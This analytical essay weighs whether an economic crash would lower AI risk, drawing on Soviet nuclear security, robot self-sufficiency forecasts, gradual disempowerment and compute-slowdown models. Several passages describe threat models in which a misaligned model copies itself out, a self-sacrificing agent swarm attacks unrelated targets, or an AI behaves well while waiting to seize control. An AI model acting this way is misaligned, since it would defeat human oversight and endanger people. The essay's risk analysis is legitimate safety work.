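Suppose a company releases four new models a year, and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is about 8%. In a slump, the company releases only two models. If worse testing raises the risk of each to 3%, the chance of at least one incident falls to about 6%. If the risk of each rises to 5%, the chance is nearly 10%. Halving the number of releases lowers the overall risk unless the risk per release roughly doubles, and the injury studies found nothing close to a doubling.

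This is a good reply for new models, though governments might keep paying for AI in a crisis, which would weaken it. It does not cover models already in use. If a company has 1,000 agents working for customers and dismisses half of the people who watch them, it still has 1,000 agents. So the danger of a slump depends partly on how much AI is already running when it starts, and on whether anyone continues to look after it.

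### What the Soviet collapse left behind

Something similar happened with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The breakup left nearly 30,000 warheads and hundreds of tonnes of material for making more. More than 3,000 of the long-range warheads were in newly independent Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and the state often paid its soldiers and nuclear workers months late. Russia was building far fewer weapons than before, but it still had to guard the old ones.

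Some nuclear material leaked. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear research plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The plant's accounts allowed for small losses in processing, and he kept his thefts below that limit. Inflation had destroyed the value of his pay, and he hoped to buy household appliances. The police found the uranium by luck, when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen batteries. The following year a naval officer stole uranium fuel from a poorly guarded store near Murmansk. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that had probably come from Russia.

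Missile parts and skills were also for sale. Iraq obtained guidance equipment from dismantled Russian submarine missiles, and in 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile engineers who were about to fly to North Korea.

There is no confirmed case of a stolen Soviet warhead. The known thefts of uranium were small compared with the roughly 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, though the number of undetected thefts is unknown. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. The military units that guarded the weapons largely held together while much of the rest of the state was failing.

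Foreign money helped a great deal. In 1991 the US Congress set aside up to $400 million for the Nunn-Lugar programme, which over the next two decades spent billions on destroying missiles, moving warheads and securing stores. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. It also agreed to buy 500 tonnes from Russia, diluted into fuel for power stations. The United States, the European Union and Japan helped set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they had less reason to work for anyone else.

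It is hard to say how much would have leaked without this help, since Russia's own guards also helped prevent leaks. But the case shows that a failing state can keep its most dangerous technology mostly under control if a few institutions keep working and someone else pays. The help came from rich countries that were not in crisis. In a worldwide depression there might be no such donor, and the countries with the most advanced AI could be among those in trouble.

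AI would also be harder to guard than nuclear material in some ways. Smirnov had to carry uranium out of a building, which left less of it at his plant. A thief could copy a trained model and leave the original in place, so the owner might not notice and could never be sure of getting every copy back. Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware, which would keep some thieves from using it, much as a stolen warhead is of limited use to someone without the codes or the skill to maintain it. But if its guards were busy looking for other work, a sufficiently capable misaligned system might copy itself out without a thief, which a warhead cannot do.

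## What each kind of alignment failure needs from a working economy

A misaligned model that copied itself out of a failing company would still need working computers and someone to keep the power on. Other failures need much more, including years of further investment. The table compares five kinds of failure by whether they need new frontier models, working institutions, or economic surplus, the output a society has left to invest after meeting its current needs.

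| Failure | New frontier models? | Working institutions? | Economic surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system in use misbehaves | No | Only someone to run it | No |
| A model runs outside its developer's control | Not for a short escape; probably for a lasting one | Only power and networks | Little, while other people's machines keep running |
| AI suddenly takes control | Yes | Yes, until AI can maintain its own hardware | Yes, to build the AI and later the robots |
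| Many automated systems fail together | No, if existing systems already run essential services | Yes, beforehand, so that automation can spread | Yes, beforehand |
| People gradually lose their influence to AI | Yes, for the later stages | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout, and a great deal of it |

These are rough judgements about typical cases. The row on sudden takeover is the most disputed, because nobody knows how long AI would keep needing human workers.

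### What a halt in development would leave behind

If every company stopped training more capable models, people could keep using the existing ones, which would still misbehave. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's published parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can keep using the model after its developer closes. If the developer of a closed model shut down, whoever bought the company's assets would probably get the parameters.

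Running a large model takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose an open-weight model has a trillion parameters that take up one byte each, and a chip has 140 gigabytes of memory. The parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes, so eight chips can hold them and leave 120 gigabytes for the other data the model needs while running. If a server with eight such chips draws 10 kilowatts, it uses about as much power as four electric kettles. A small company could run such a server in an ordinary building, and a town with its own hydroelectric dam could run several while the national grid was down.

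How long this could go on depends on how quickly chips fail. If 5% broke each year and nobody made new ones, 60% would be left after ten years and 36% after 20. If 25% broke each year, only 6% would be left after ten. Both rates are hypothetical, and the real one would depend on heat, dust and how hard people ran the chips. A chip can become uneconomic long before it stops working, so Doctorow's point that AI chips lose value quickly doesn't show that they fail quickly. If nobody were making better chips, people would also have less reason to throw the old ones away.

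People could also keep improving what existing models can do by giving them better tools or training them further on particular tasks, so a halt in frontier development would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. An institutional breakdown with long power cuts would slow it more, because most of the installed chips would stop running.

### A model that gets away

A model outside its developer's control could run on machines that other people power and repair, so it wouldn't necessarily need its own data centre. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype, built on open-weight models, that keeps itself running on other people's hardware. A short escape may therefore be possible without new frontier models. METR found that agents could not survive a serious effort to shut them down, so a lasting escape would probably require either new frontier models or weaker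 defenders. An institutional breakdown might weaken those defenders.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks sufficiently capable models could be close. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage could grow after that if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

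This forecast is about better models, so it assumes that development continues. Amodei believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. But a year is a short time for an economy, and developers have probably already paid for many of the chips that will train the next few models, so a crash would have to come almost immediately to prevent those models from being built. A botnet also runs on other people's computers, so it would stop working if those computers lost power.

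Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. He also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. His argument is stronger on who should make the rules than on whether the forecast is right.

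Amodei wants to slow capabilities while speeding up safety work, and a slump would not reliably do both. He proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally seeking a global agreement. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Training carefully, looking inside a model, and holding it back all cost money, so a slump could weaken these safeguards even as it delayed the next model.

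### Whether a takeover could outlast the human supply chain

A sudden takeover would need more capable AI than an escape, and so more investment beforehand. It is less clear what the AI would need afterwards. Chips fail, power stations need repairs, and people do most of the work of mining materials and making replacements. According to one argument, AI that killed or crippled humanity would soon stop working too, so a takeover could not outlast the human supply chain.

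In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR forecasts when AI could stop depending on humans. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing without any humans. It would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories and build its own robots. She considers this plausible within five to ten years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient, able to keep running without humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

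Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. Human hands are extremely good at handling objects, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is too expensive to use. He also expects production to take a long time to grow. When he saw sidewalk delivery robots, they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't.

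Building 100 million robots might take more than a decade, even if the robots worked well. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Faster growth would shorten this, and robots that broke down often would lengthen it. An economic breakdown could also interrupt production, because somebody has to keep paying for the factories.

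AI would need knowledge as well as robots. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have unwritten knowledge of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may be good at learning by trial and error. Her reply is reasonable, but it depends on years of profitable automation before the takeover.

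However, AI could take control before it became self-sufficient. It might wait and behave well while people built the robots and factories it needed. It might also bargain with people or pay them to work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI system tells them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because places such as a mine in Chile need workers on site, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough.

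Lee doubts that people would tolerate such an arrangement, but that probably depends on their alternatives. Workers with other jobs and a functioning government could refuse, but in a depression many might take orders from whoever could pay or feed them. The transition might also be short. A summary of another interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, describes AI that is better than any human expert at computer work, which Cotra expects in the early 2030s. Such AI could use human labour to build robots, and within one or two years it might run factories and mines and make repairs without people.

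The supply-chain argument is much stronger against extinction than against takeover. AI that still needed people would have a reason to keep them alive, but it could control them the whole time. It would also have a reason to keep the economy going. A patient misaligned system might work hard to prevent a depression, because a depression would delay the robots and chips it needed.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people to have many tools for resisting a misaligned AI, including comparably powerful AI on their side. But friendly AI would also need chips, electricity and someone to authorise its use, and a government that could not pay its engineers might have trouble providing them.

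### Many systems failing together

Automated systems could also do great damage without any plan to take control. In Christiano's sudden scenario, influence-seeking systems fail together during a crisis, but ordinary faults could also coincide. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure.

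For example, suppose ten banks each use an AI model that has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the models are different and fail independently, the chance that at least half the banks fail in the same year is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same model and a fault affects every copy, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases.

This kind of failure depends more on past prosperity than on present prosperity. Once the models have been built and institutions have adopted them, a crash would not undo that. It might make the problem worse for a while, because if half the AI suppliers went bankrupt, their customers would probably move to the survivors, and more institutions would share the same models. In a longer breakdown, institutions might give up automation they could no longer afford, and the risk would fall.

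Even a very large failure might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a financial collapse or a global communications failure would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. They also think a civilisation can recover without rebuilding the same institutions or technologies. Anyone who claims that a failure would be existential therefore has to explain why people would not survive or could not recover.

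### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a fault or a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could eventually leave people with no influence over the economy, culture or the state. This could happen even if each AI system did the task its owner gave it. This alignment failure is unusual because the main problem is that institutions stop serving people.

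The paper argues that institutions serve people now, however imperfectly, because people influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. It describes the second, less visible influence as more important. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because she earns money too.

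States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This has given governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights, since an educated workforce makes a country richer and a motivated army makes it stronger. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear. This has limited how destructive beliefs can become.

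AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI that was better than people at almost all mental work would leave few tasks to move to. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to faster rivals. Employers can also copy an AI worker cheaply, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. As people came to expect automation, they would spend less on training for the remaining jobs, which would make them easier to replace. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages and then collapse before automation is complete, so wages would be a poor warning sign.

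The process might begin while AI still works alongside people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Competition would favour those teams if they were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

### How the losses reinforce one another

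Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. If wages fell, for instance, a healthy state could help by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. But companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same to win looser regulation, which would raise its profits and give it more money for lobbying.

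A remedy for an economic problem can also create a political one. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still buy food, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. If the government cut the payments, people could not threaten to strike, because nobody would need their work. AI surveillance might let the police stop protests before they grew. People might also get their news and much of their company from AI, which would affect whether they wanted to protest.

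Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible and might end in human extinction. They suggest tracking AI's share of output, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of important decisions. But such rules would reduce the profit from AI, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind others. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

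This failure depends on a thriving AI economy more than any other in the table. Companies have to keep improving AI and find it profitable to replace people, and a state has to protect the profits. A long depression could slow this by leaving companies less to invest. A milder downturn might not, since employers under pressure could replace workers with AI to save on wages, as CitriniResearch imagined.

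### Everyone, or only most people

*Gradual Disempowerment* may better explain how most people would lose power than how everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main criticism, argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it heavily. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies, perhaps only a few dozen people, could ask truthful AI for advice, learn that they were about to lose control and agree to prevent it. On this view, well-aligned AI would produce an extreme concentration of human power. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

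Defenders of the paper reply that people can legally own something without controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Ownership also depends on a state that will enforce it, and someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn back lost savings as a worker can. Grace doubts that people who could not compete with AI for jobs would do well against it in investing, persuasion or political strategy.

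The example of the king is weaker than it first appears, because English and French kings lost much of their power through civil wars and revolutions that nobody could have missed. The critics seem right that a small group of owners with trustworthy AI would be hard to disempower by accident. The defenders' case would be much stronger if the AI were even moderately misaligned. In either case, most people would lose their influence, and the process would need a rich AI economy.

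A gradual failure would also need people to put up with it for years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress and a largely passive public. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but AI now also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

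Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make revolts easier to suppress. But a government would need to have such AI first, so an earlier revolt might succeed. Gradual disempowerment could therefore provoke a revolt that destroys the stability it depends on before the process is complete.

### Prosperity that looks like breakdown

This kind of prosperity might be hard to tell from a depression for people without income. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy appears wealthy. AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making goods for people because serving AI paid better.

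Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then triples output to 300, but labour's share falls to 5%, so wages fall to 15. If competition for land and energy also doubles the price of housing, food and heating, wages would buy an eighth as much of these necessities as before. Output, and perhaps investment in AI, would be at a record high, but families without shares or government payments would fall behind on their rent, and the shops that served them would close.

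With so few people in work, this would count as an economic breakdown even during a boom. The breakdown would not protect anyone from AI, because frontier development would have all the money it needed. It might also be impossible to tell whether economic breakdown or loss of control came first, since people would be losing their jobs and their influence in the same years, for the same reason.

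## How far frontier AI development depends on money and stable institutions

An economic breakdown could delay or prevent a sudden takeover by AI if it slowed or stopped frontier development. The size of the slowdown would depend largely on compute, because it accounts for over half of a leading AI company's costs. It would also depend on researchers and the few factories that can make advanced chips.

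### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a programmer an hour.

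Their model starts with training compute, C, and algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how much developers get out of each unit of compute. If better methods let a company train an equally good system with half the computation, A has doubled. The time horizon, Y, depends on the two multiplied together:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute they use for experiments, then

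growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

where λ sets how much extra experiments help and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As algorithms improve, the same experiments produce a smaller percentage gain. So A can grow steadily only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, and its growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

Suppose companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate, g. Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon when A × C rises by 1%. Then

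growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The paper puts γ at 0.454 in this model and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 through larger training runs and by another 2.7 through better algorithms, or about 7.7 in total.

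Two things can grow steadily for years without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes by nearly the same methods. If that part of the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

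A single slope fit the data well, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be perfect. The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, perhaps because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. But the test had only 30 data points from two model families, and some of the flattening remained, so Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive.

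### What slower growth would do

The time horizon has historically doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a thousandfold rise, from one hour to about six months of full-time work, would take almost ten doublings, or 5.8 years. If compute grew half as fast, the same rise would take 11.6 years.

The doubling time has since shortened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves were less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

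| Doubling time | Years to a thousandfold rise | Years if compute grows half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 131 days | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 89 days | 2.4 | 4.9 |

If compute growth were halved, AI at its most recent pace would still improve faster than it did on the old trend with normal compute growth. But the recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do.

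Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and AI reaches a one-week time horizon seven years late instead of two.

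A crash could be much worse than a slowdown, because compute might stop growing. AI would still improve for a while, since researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and algorithms had been getting 3.5 times more efficient each year (the paper's estimate). With compute frozen, efficiency would rise about sevenfold in five years, and the time horizon would rise about 2.5-fold, compared with about 380-fold on the seven-month trend. If the crash also halved the available compute, the time horizon would rise only about 1.4-fold.

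These figures may even be too optimistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would benefit less from these innovations.

### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

The model assumes that compute is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable.

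An appendix adds researchers to the model. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year, it finds that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring people therefore makes little difference, but AI workers could make a large one because a company can add them much faster than it can hire people.

The same estimates show how much AI labour it would take to make up for lost compute. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and its growth rate then halved. To keep the time horizon growing at its old rate, effective research labour, human and AI together, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year.

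*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

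Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that there was a single jump and that progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

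In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. If better algorithms and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units while compute still contributes one requires three from algorithms. Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress with labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

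These conversions are very uncertain. In a July 2026 note, a researcher at METR guessed that a 3.5-fold speed-up for researchers would be enough to double overall progress.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI lets researchers test ten times as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy ten times as much compute to test them. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute rise by the same factor, 45% of the gain comes from compute. Of METR's 80%, AI would then account for 44 percentage points and the extra compute for 36. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

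Tadepalli's split assumes that a company can buy more compute without paying more per unit. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic has been paying a premium for compute at short notice. If higher prices limited how far the company expanded its experiments, AI deserves more of the credit than the split gives it.

The 2026 evidence weakens the assumption that AI labour cannot make up for missing compute, but it does not show that AI research could do without new chips. AI researchers run on chips themselves, so a company that lost half its compute would have to choose between running its AI researchers and running the experiments they proposed. And the speed-up happened at a company whose compute was growing rapidly. If AI labour did become a good substitute for compute, a crash would do little to slow a company that already had capable AI researchers and enough chips to run them, but it would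 slow other companies much more.

### How exposed the companies are

Anthropic's accounts show how much money frontier development now needs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than under its long-term deals. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.

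Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's finances are much safer in the near term. Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and in November it raised more than $81 billion from its share sale. Together these would cover the $70 billion about three times over. A crash in early 2027 would therefore be unlikely to stop Anthropic's work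 that year, though it could make the later payments very hard to meet.

Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing capacity could bankrupt it if customers stopped buying, because it would owe money for capacity it did not need. But the commitments also mean that other companies are already building that capacity. If those companies finish, Anthropic or someone else will have the compute.

Anthropic's revenue could fall in a slump. Price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Companies with less cash would be in trouble sooner, particularly if they had borrowed heavily. In 2025 a commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* noted that OpenAI was taking on tens of billions of dollars in debt while sending 20% of its revenue to Microsoft. Private investors often pay in instalments and can withhold later ones if they lose confidence, so a large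 funding announcement may overstate what a company could spend after a crash.

The AI industry is likely to become more dependent on new investment. So far, the leading companies have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks speeding it up further would require dramatic economic changes. Some slowdown therefore looks likely even without a crash.

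### What a crash removes and what it leaves

An AI market crash would make it hard for companies to sell shares, borrow or start new data centres. The data centres they had already built would remain, and could keep running despite the companies' debts.

For example, suppose a company owns a data centre that brings in $3 billion a year in rent, costs $0.5 billion a year to run and has $2.1 billion a year of debt payments. If rents fall by 20%, its income drops to $2.4 billion, which leaves $1.9 billion after running costs, so it cannot pay its lenders. But whoever takes over the data centre still makes money by running it unless rents fall by more than 80%, so the chips stay switched on under a new owner.

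Compute would therefore get cheaper. An AI company can cut its spending on training quickly, while a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself, so owners would have spare chips and few customers. If the price fell from $3 to $1 per chip-hour, a laboratory whose budget fell from $9 billion to $3 billion could still buy 3 billion chip-hours. Cloud companies and investors would suffer most. AI developers might be about as well off as before, if they weren't locked into contracts at the old price.

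Cheap compute after a crash could also help new competitors. Researchers no longer under pressure to release products might try designs that need less data and fewer chips. If one of these worked, the crash would have sped up some AI research. But companies can already afford to try unusual designs, so this is a weak reason to expect faster progress after a crash than before it.

The model links progress to growth in compute, but cheap chips only preserve the existing level. A surviving company could still increase its compute somewhat by renting chips that others had given up. If it quadrupled its compute this way, it would gain about as much as it used to in a year, and then it would have to wait for new chips.

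Something similar happened to the telecommunications industry after companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre. By some estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use after the crash. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of reported assets, and investors later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. The cables still worked, and cheap capacity helped internet companies offer video a few years later. But new construction collapsed, and the share price of Corning, a leading fibre maker, fell by about 99%. Fibre can last for decades, so the industry had time for demand to catch up. AI companies would have much less time, because today's chips will be outdated in a few years.

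Investors might also push laboratories to change what they work on. *Finance and AI Timelines* argued that in a bear market investors would demand profits, so companies would build products such as customer-service systems and invest less in AI that does AI research. This has turned out to be only partly right, because coding tools are now profitable and also speed up research. The two aims therefore conflict less than they seemed to in 2025.

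Companies could still save money by cutting experiments. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that before a model's final training run, companies pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A company could cut much of this spending and still produce its next model on time, using ideas it had already tested, but the cuts would hurt it later, when it ran out of those ideas.

Rich parent companies could support frontier development through a crash. Another commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* thought that Google and xAI had enough money to continue on their own, and that Microsoft and Amazon might rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is the best example, since it can pay for AI research with profits from its other businesses. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out compute, so a glut of compute would hurt them. Even if they survived a crash comfortably, they could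 decide to spend less on AI.

Falling share prices alone are a poor predictor of AI progress. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, but AI compute kept growing both times.

Research can continue even in a depression. US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment reached about 25%. Yet the number of research staff in American manufacturing rose from about 6,300 in 1927 to 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940. The chemical company DuPont developed neoprene and nylon during these years. Independent inventors did worse, and patent applications fell by more than a third between 1929 and 1933. Research survived best inside large companies that could pay for it themselves, which fits the argument that rich parent companies could keep AI research going. But a 1930s chemistry laboratory needed mostly salaries and modest equipment. Frontier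 AI would be much harder to protect because each new generation needs more chips.

### Whether governments would pay

Governments could fund frontier development if private investors stopped. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would seek more defence and national security work after a crash, as a more reliable source of income. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million, so all four would cover only about 1% of what Anthropic has to spend in the next 12 months. Governments would have to spend far more to replace private investors.

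The United States could afford to support one frontier AI company at $70 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of its output, whereas NASA's budget reached about 0.7% in 1966, during the race to the Moon. But if compute kept growing fourfold each year, as it has recently, and its price fell by a quarter each year, the bill would triple annually. After three years it would reach about $1.9 trillion, or roughly 6% of US output. A government might pay that in a war. In peacetime it would more likely fund slower growth, so with state support, AI development would probably slow rather than halt.

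China might be less exposed to a crash. Chatham House describes Chinese AI as funded by a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, with research spread across universities, smaller companies and hedge funds. Chinese developers have also favoured smaller, cheaper open models, so Chatham House expects China to gain customers if American companies raise their prices and retreat to government work. The strengths it describes are low prices and practical uses, which would not necessarily help China take over the most expensive frontier research. Chatham House also thought language models were reaching a plateau, which METR's measurements contradict. If a crash came while AI was still improving quickly, the American and Chinese governments would have a stronger reason to step in.

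The commenter who expected Microsoft and Amazon to rescue the laboratories also thought rivalry would lead the United States and China to fund AI development themselves if private companies could no longer pay for it. The two countries might also be more willing to agree on a pause if they were short of money.

Famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in North Korea in the 1990s, yet the country tested a nuclear device in 2006 and a much more powerful one in 2017. Hardship evidently does not stop a government from funding a project it thinks its survival depends on. However, North Korea was reproducing a technology the United States had first tested in 1945, and it needed only a small amount of fissile material. A poor state might similarly copy and run existing AI models, but it would struggle to train the most capable ones.

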